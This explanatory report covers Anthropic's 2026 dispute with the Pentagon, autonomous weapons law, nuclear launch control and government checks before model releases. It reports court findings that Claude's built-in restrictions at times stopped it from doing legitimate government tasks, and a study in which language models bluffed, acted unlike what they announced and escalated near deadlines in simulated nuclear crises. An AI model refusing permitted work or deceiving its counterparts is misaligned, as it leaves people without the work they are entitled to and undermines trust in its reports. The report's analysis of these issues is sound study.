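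Automating slowly is easiest to defend at a port where the machines are no faster than people and many workers are close to retirement. It is much harder to defend in medicine, where a delay meant to protect doctors' jobs could leave patients without treatment. Shrinking a workforce through retirement also means hiring fewer young people, which can worsen the shortage of first jobs described in the American and French studies.

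## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and ordered its products removed. A federal judge in California struck down one of these designations in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

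### Two limits in the contract

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited the two disputed uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls these limits purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or block prohibited uses, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow the terms.

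Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model could resolve this technical objection. Anthropic also objected to surveillance, arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This is a non-technical constraint, because a more capable model would only make the surveillance more effective.

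Suppose an analyst needs two hours to build a profile of one American from commercial data that an agency can buy without a warrant. A thousand analysts, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need centuries to profile the whole population:

(330 million × 2 hours) ÷ (1,000 × 2,000 hours per year) = 330 years

The cost of labor therefore protects most people's privacy, even where the law doesn't. AI agents could remove that protection without anyone breaking the law.

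### The ultimatum and the ban

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could join GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

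The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

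### What a supply chain designation does

A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally stop buying, but a supply chain designation also lets the Pentagon keep the supplier's products out of the work that other contractors do for it. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

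Hegseth used two laws. The first, Section 3252, dates from 2011 and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its function. Under both laws, the official must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

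Both laws would clearly apply to a company that hid spying software in its routers. The courts had to decide whether either law also applied to Anthropic, which had openly stated in a contract what it would not allow.

Anthropic filed two cases because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while it challenged the designation under the older law in a California trial court, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Neither law let Hegseth order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, and government lawyers conceded that he had no statutory basis for such an order. They also told the California court that the designation under the older law did not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

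### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Much of her evidence came from officials' own statements. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because the company was becoming hostile "through the press".

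Other government actions were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which implied that the military needed it. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

Michael also warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it or shut it down. The government did not rebut this evidence but argued that a future version might contain hidden harmful changes. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

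Lin struck down the designation under the older law and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She left the Pentagon "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

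The majority's main concern was that Claude might fail when the military needed it. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. One known case, in 2025, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

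The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about this use. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

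Anthropic's inability to reach deployed models did not persuade the majority, because the military will need new versions and cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". Anthropic's good intentions did not matter either, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

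The fear of unexpected refusals is reasonable because, as with Doctronic's prescription renewals, a clean test record cannot rule out rare failures. A model that refused 0.3% of legitimate military requests could, with some luck, get through 1,000 test requests without a refusal. At 10,000 requests a day, the military would then get about 30 refusals daily. But every supplier's model carries this risk, and signing an "all lawful uses" clause would not have retrained Claude. The better argument for singling out Anthropic is that a company with known objections to some missions might train its next model to refuse them. The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic planned to do this secretly.

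Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

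The majority's textual point is fair, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary". But its reading could also cover a drone maker whose software keeps its aircraft away from airports, since that software also denies a function by design. The company's main protection would be the requirement that exclusion be necessary for national security, but the majority gave the Pentagon wide latitude on that question.

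### Where the rulings conflict

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk? | An adversary who might covertly sabotage a system | Anyone who might manipulate how a product works, whatever the motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
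| Result | Designation under the 2011 law struck down | Designation under the 2018 law upheld |

The different laws explain the first disagreement, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The disagreement about motive is harder to explain, because the Pentagon relied heavily on Michael's memo in both cases. However, Lin was also judging a ban across the whole government and an order for contractors to boycott the company. A refused contract term does not explain measures that broad, though it explains the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain much better.

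On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, though three cases are too few to support a confident forecast.

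The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude is still in effect, and contractors may stop using Claude even where the law doesn't require it. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI then published parts of the contract, which allows use for all lawful purposes but bars the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep control of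 its safety software and run its models only in the cloud.

Press reports indicate that Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Google reportedly agreed in April to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose. Its contract reportedly states that the AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

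OpenAI's limits look similar to Anthropic's, but OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on the Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI says its contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, though critics have questioned whether the published wording does this. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". His company had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work.

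### Elected officials and private suppliers

The Pentagon's case is about legitimacy. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but not Anthropic's board. A rifle maker does not choose the battles, and if every software supplier forbade different missions, officers would have to check several contracts before acting. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, but an officer facing a missile attack could not wait for that call.

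The Pentagon also argued that law and military policy already covered Anthropic's concerns, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would have had little effect at first, but they would still have given a company a say in what later administrations could do.

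Anthropic's defenders can accept that elected officials decide when and how to fight, and still argue that military authority doesn't make a model reliable and that the maker usually knows best how its product fails. Anthropic also wasn't giving the military orders by declining to sell, since it claimed no right to stop the military from using other tools for the same missions. The "all lawful uses" standard offers little protection where the law has fallen behind the technology, as Anthropic believes it has on surveillance. Congress could fill that gap with rules that have a legitimacy a company's terms of service lack.

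The free speech organization FIRE (2026) and allied civil liberties groups argued in a brief to Lin's court that the Constitution protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards, as speech. Lin did not need to decide that question, because she found that the government had punished the company for its public statements.

These positions conflict less than one might expect from the lawsuits, because the Pentagon can buy from another company if Anthropic does not accept its terms. It is harder to say whether the government may also stop other companies from using Anthropic's product in their military work. It has a legitimate interest in doing so if a subcontractor's software could fail in combat, but Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already include ways to manage risky subcontractors.

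### When the buyer can go elsewhere

A single supplier's refusal blocks a use only if nobody else will provide it. Suppose four companies make good enough models, and each has a 50% chance of refusing a given military use. The chance that all four refuse is:

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

AI companies influence one another's decisions. When one refuses the Pentagon's terms, its rivals have a chance to win the work, which makes accepting those terms more attractive. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and pressure from staff could lead several companies to adopt the same limits.

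The Pentagon found another supplier within hours but gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that replacing the model was not easy. Anthropic's refusal therefore had some practical effect in the short term. There is no public evidence that the refusal prevented an autonomous attack or a surveillance program, and the Pentagon denies that it planned to use Claude for either.

The designation made refusing much more expensive. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. Anthropic had the most reason to make that estimate large, and Lin's preliminary order in March stopped many of the measures before anyone could see their effect. Even so, a company that could afford to lose one military contract may be unwilling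 to risk its business with every defense contractor. The government can also press an AI company in other ways, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June.

Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking a designation. If she is right, the ruling could do more to discourage refusals than competition does. But if only one or two companies could build the best models, their refusal could deny the military a capability that both Congress and the president wanted it to have, and the argument for letting elected officials overrule the companies would be much stronger.

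## Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Anthropic refused to supply Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, but that limit covered only its own product. No treaty bans autonomous weapon systems, and US policy allows them, though most need a special review. The limits on military use come mainly from the law of war, which covers every weapon, and from rules that armed forces write for themselves. Several governments have gone further on nuclear weapons, promising that a human will decide whether to launch.

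### The law of war

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its core rules as binding custom.

The rule of distinction allows attacks on fighters and military objects but not on civilians or civilian buildings. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be wrong. The Protocol also requires states to review whether each new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

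Legal review works best for a weapon that stays the same, such as a missile, which will behave next year much as it did in testing. Frequent updates to an AI model can make its legal review out of date, just as they can make an FDA clearance out of date.

Suppose software compares drone video with intercepted radio signals and flags a warehouse next to a family's home as a workshop for enemy attack drones. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US targeting doctrine requires positive identification of the target, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a commander approves a strike.

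An analyst first checks whether the building is a workshop. If the video is three weeks old, the enemy may have left and refugees may have moved in. The commander then weighs the value of destroying the workshop against the likely harm to the family. The law has no formula for weighing drones against lives, so she must use her judgment, and two reasonable commanders could disagree. She must also consider using a smaller bomb or striking when the family is out. If a child appears in the yard just before the strike, she must reconsider and may have to cancel it.

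If she instead sends a drone to circle the town for six hours and attack any workshop it finds, she has to make the same judgments before launch, about buildings nobody has yet identified. She can make this easier by limiting the area, the time and the kind of target. A weapon that looks for warships in an empty stretch of ocean may raise few legal problems, but giving it the same freedom over a town could make the attack unlawful.

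### Responsibility for a misidentified target

A state must pay compensation if its forces break the law of war, but an honest and reasonable mistake might not count as a violation. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building the Taliban had seized. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

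AI makes it harder to determine who was careless. The operator can say she trusted the software, and its maker can say the military decided how to use it. A commander is responsible for crimes by subordinates that she should have prevented, but software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The best case against the commander would be that she knew the system often made mistakes and approved its targets without checking them.

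NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a US defense official as saying that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This settles who is formally responsible, but if the operator had no realistic chance of spotting the software's mistake, holding her responsible is unfair to her and little comfort to victims.

### Directive 3000.09

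The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It distinguishes autonomous weapon systems, which choose their own targets once activated, from semi-autonomous ones. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find and rank potential targets for the operator.

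Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and has passed a legal review. The table shows how this works for three weapons.

| Weapon | What selects the target | Senior review |
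|---|---|---|
| A homing missile fired at a particular group of tanks | The operator | No |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | The weapon | No |
| A drone that searches for vehicles and attacks them | The weapon | Yes, twice |

Both kinds of weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", as Human Rights Watch (2023) complained. Some flexibility is justified, because a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond and could sink if its gun couldn't fire without a person's approval. But the vagueness makes it hard for an outsider to show that the Pentagon has broken its own rule.

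The directive does not require a human in the loop, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier version. The official who spoke to NOTUS nevertheless said the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That may describe military practice, but the directive's text allows weapons that choose their own targets.

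It is also unclear whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggests that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or the Pentagon had waived the review. The deputy defense secretary can waive it "in cases of urgent military need", when commanders would also be most eager to use an untested weapon.

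### The overdue revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The deadline passed on September 3, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. It may have missed the deadline or kept the revision private.

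The main dispute over the revision is whether it should cover software that directs weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that it should, because a program that assigns targets to hundreds of drones makes the lethal decision and the drones only carry it out. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors a more modest update. CSIS's argument is persuasive for software that orders strikes by itself, but software that only recommends strikes would remain outside the senior review, even if the people who approve its recommendations rarely reject one.

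Congress may write some of these rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill that would make the existing review a legal requirement. The bill would also require systems to let operators intervene and to record how they selected targets, and it would require the military to log failures and near misses. The House version gives the Pentagon more freedom. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the new revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thinks Congress should protect the human role in decisions to use force.

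### An Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30 that the military would create an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the 12th combatant command, on the same level as the commands that run US operations in the Middle East and the Pacific. The Army, Navy and other services would each set up a matching command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

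An internal Pentagon memo of November 30 assigns the Autonomous Warfare Command to quickly build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons. The Pentagon plans to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. The Senate's draft bill includes a similar command, so legislators seem more likely to argue over its powers than to reject it.

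The command would not by itself change the rules on autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 directive, its commander would still need approval from the three senior officials, none of whom would work for the command. But the command would give autonomous weapons a four-star advocate and a large budget, while nobody of comparable rank has the main job of defending the review.

### Targeting in the wars of 2026

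Kane and Chaudhry report that the US military used the AI model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. The military carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven's managers say the system has since handled 5,000 targets in a day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

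These figures do not show how long anyone spent on each target, because that depends on the number of reviewers. Suppose 50 people are on duty at all times. With 1,000 targets in a day, each target could get:

50 × 24 × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 = 72 minutes

At 1,000 targets an hour, the same 50 people would have three minutes for each. An hour may be enough to check the video's date and look for signs of civilians, but three minutes probably is not, unless others have already done most of the checking. Outsiders can't judge how much checking took place unless the Pentagon publishes its staffing and rejection rates.

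Maven's accuracy is just as uncertain. In tests by an Army corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon has no independent test to show it. In 2025, Hegseth cut about half the staff of the office that tests weapons. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, but the test result and the staff cuts do not depend on his opinions.

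Early in the war, the United States struck a girls' school in Iran and killed 156 people, 120 of them children. The evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and databases that did not share information, not an AI mistake. Better image recognition would not have corrected an old record that listed the school as a military site. A person with enough time might have noticed the error, so the pace of strikes matters even when the software works as designed.

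An earlier case from Gaza shows how cursory human review can be. +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli system called Lavender flagged about 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to its investigation, officers put the error rate at 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged, and spent about 20 seconds on each decision. At that pace, one officer could approve the whole list in about five working weeks. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. If it is accurate, Lavender had a human in the loop and would have counted as semi-autonomous under the US definitions.

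In Ukraine, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. Most still need a radio link to a pilot, and a typical strike takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Jamming can cut that link, which gives both armies a strong reason to let drones complete strikes without a pilot. Russia has gone furthest toward this with a drone called the V2U. Target-recognition software is already routine in Ukraine, but CSIS does not think anyone has yet fielded a drone that completes an entire mission by itself.

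### Whether AI can spare civilians

The White House memorandum says AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a similar argument for years. He argues that a machine feels no fear or anger and does not have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed. Human soldiers kill civilians by mistake and sometimes on purpose. If a machine identified targets better than they do, refusing to use it would lead to more civilian deaths, and the duty of precaution might require a commander to use it.

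The usual reply is that faster targeting leads to more strikes. Suppose human planners produce 100 strikes a day and get 5% of them wrong, while planners with AI produce 400 and get only 2% wrong:

Human planners: 100 × 0.05 = 5 mistaken strikes a day

Planners with AI: 400 × 0.02 = 8 mistaken strikes a day

More civilians die each day, even though each strike is safer. Supporters can answer that a faster campaign may end sooner. If the war lasted 60 days without AI and 30 with it, the total number of mistaken strikes would fall from 300 to 240. But it is very hard to know in advance whether AI will shorten a war. Senator Ruben Gallego fears that easier killing will make it easier to go to war.

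Some opponents would object even to a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon, because they think a person should take moral responsibility for each decision to kill. This objection is strongest for weapons that target people and much weaker for guns that shoot down missiles.

Arkin's argument may be right, and it can be tested. The military could give human analysts and AI the same archived surveillance footage, for which the correct identifications are known, and count how often each mistakes a civilian for a target. In the only public comparison, which is two years old, the humans did better. Until there is a stronger comparison, the claim that AI already spares civilians has to be taken mostly on trust.

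### The Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. The treaty's members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and from November 16 to 21, 2026, they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a new protocol.

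Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The convention has 128 members and makes decisions by consensus, so one member can block a proposal that all the others support.

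Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Early in the week, a clear majority of states still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries then weakened the text. By Thursday evening, all its main parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

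On Friday the talks continued behind closed doors. Supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

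Under the final mandate, a group of government experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and the member states will decide after the drafting. Russia or the United States could therefore block a treaty at either stage. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss view is defensible because the experts now have an instrument to draft, but the mandate does not commit states to any rule.

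Løvold, of the pro-treaty group Lex International, concludes that states serious about binding rules must now look elsewhere. States did so when the same convention failed to ban landmines, and separate talks hosted by Canada produced a ban in 1997. Most countries joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did.

A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also lack the countries that matter most. It could still make such weapons less respectable and harder to buy, as the mine ban did for landmines. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the mine ban because they fear a Russian attack. A country whose enemy jams its drones would face similar pressure to abandon a ban on autonomous weapons.

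### Human control of nuclear launch

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people within an hour, and nobody could call it back. Rival governments also share an interest in preventing one, since each could be the victim of the other's faulty software. This may explain why they have agreed on more about nuclear command than about ordinary weapons.

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia had made no comparable public pledge before the Lima meeting. The US-China statement is not legally binding, and neither country can inspect the other's launch systems to verify compliance. It covers only the decision to launch, so either side could still use AI in the systems that warn its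 leader of an attack.

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. A defense law of December 2024 states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decision. The law sets no penalty. A stricter rule came with a 2024 national security memorandum from Biden, but Trump rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance in a memorandum of June 2026. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that the old memorandum had a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI, including removing the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decision.

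There is no sign that the Trump administration wants to automate a launch, and it may have removed this rule only because it was replacing the whole memorandum. The Senate's draft defense bill would replace the rule with a ban on using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to prohibit in a separate bill. The Senate had not voted on the defense bill by the summer of 2026, according to NOTUS.

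### The case for an automatic response

Some strategists think a promise of human control could weaken deterrence. In a 2019 article, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new missiles are leaving the president too little time to respond. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine could take less than half as long. Officers need part of that time to detect the attack and reach the president, who might have only a few minutes to decide. An enemy might then hope to win by killing the president first. To deter such an attack, Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an AI system that could respond even if its leaders were dead.

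The danger is a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have used far more missiles. He was right; the system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

False alarms are a problem even for a good warning system, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is one in 1,000 each year, and the system always detects one, but it also gives a convincing false alarm once every 20 years. The chance that a given alarm is real is then:

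0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 2%

A machine that launched on every alarm would start about 50 nuclear wars by mistake for each real attack it answered. A system could avoid most of this danger by waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. It reportedly waited for explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, and even then left the launch to a few officers in a bunker.

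The United States has less need for an automated nuclear launch system because its submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate days later. The argument for automation is stronger for a country with a few missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground. But such a country could also protect itself by hiding or moving its missiles, without handing the launch decision to a machine.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

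No government is known to have given a language model control of nuclear weapons. But a leader with a few minutes to decide might still ask one for advice, so how these models behave in a crisis matters. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

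Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, as can happen in a real war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of Payne's 21 games. All-out attacks on cities were rare. The models often bluffed, and they reasoned at length about what the other side believed. Nuclear threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. No model chose to surrender or make a major concession, even when losing, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

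The results also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive as a known deadline approached, so a test without one would have made it look like a safe adviser.

The 95% figure supports only limited conclusions. It comes from only 21 games, all of which began with two hostile nuclear powers already in a crisis. The models faced no real consequences and may have treated the exercise as a game to win. Newer models have since replaced all three. Payne also had no human players for comparison, and people sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games too.

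In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they changed considerably with the details of the scenario. The study used older models and did not focus on nuclear weapons.

Payne's games are therefore weak evidence about how often an AI would start a nuclear war, but good evidence that a model's restraint in one setting may not carry over to another. The deadline effect is especially worrying for nuclear command, because a president would be most likely to rely on a machine's advice when time was very short.

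## Government checks before a frontier model is released

The United States has no law that requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. Yet in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited the launch of its new models at the government's request. Officials worried that the models were too good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a more capable model would have worried them more.

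### A voluntary framework

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. It gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the government sets. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that receive the model early. The government's access period comes before the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

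Early access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in hospital and banking software, and engineers can fix 20 a day. After 30 days they would have fixed 600, leaving 400 that attackers could find once the model is public. A longer wait would let the engineers fix more, but it would also delay access for defenders who are not trusted partners.

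### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of security partners. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

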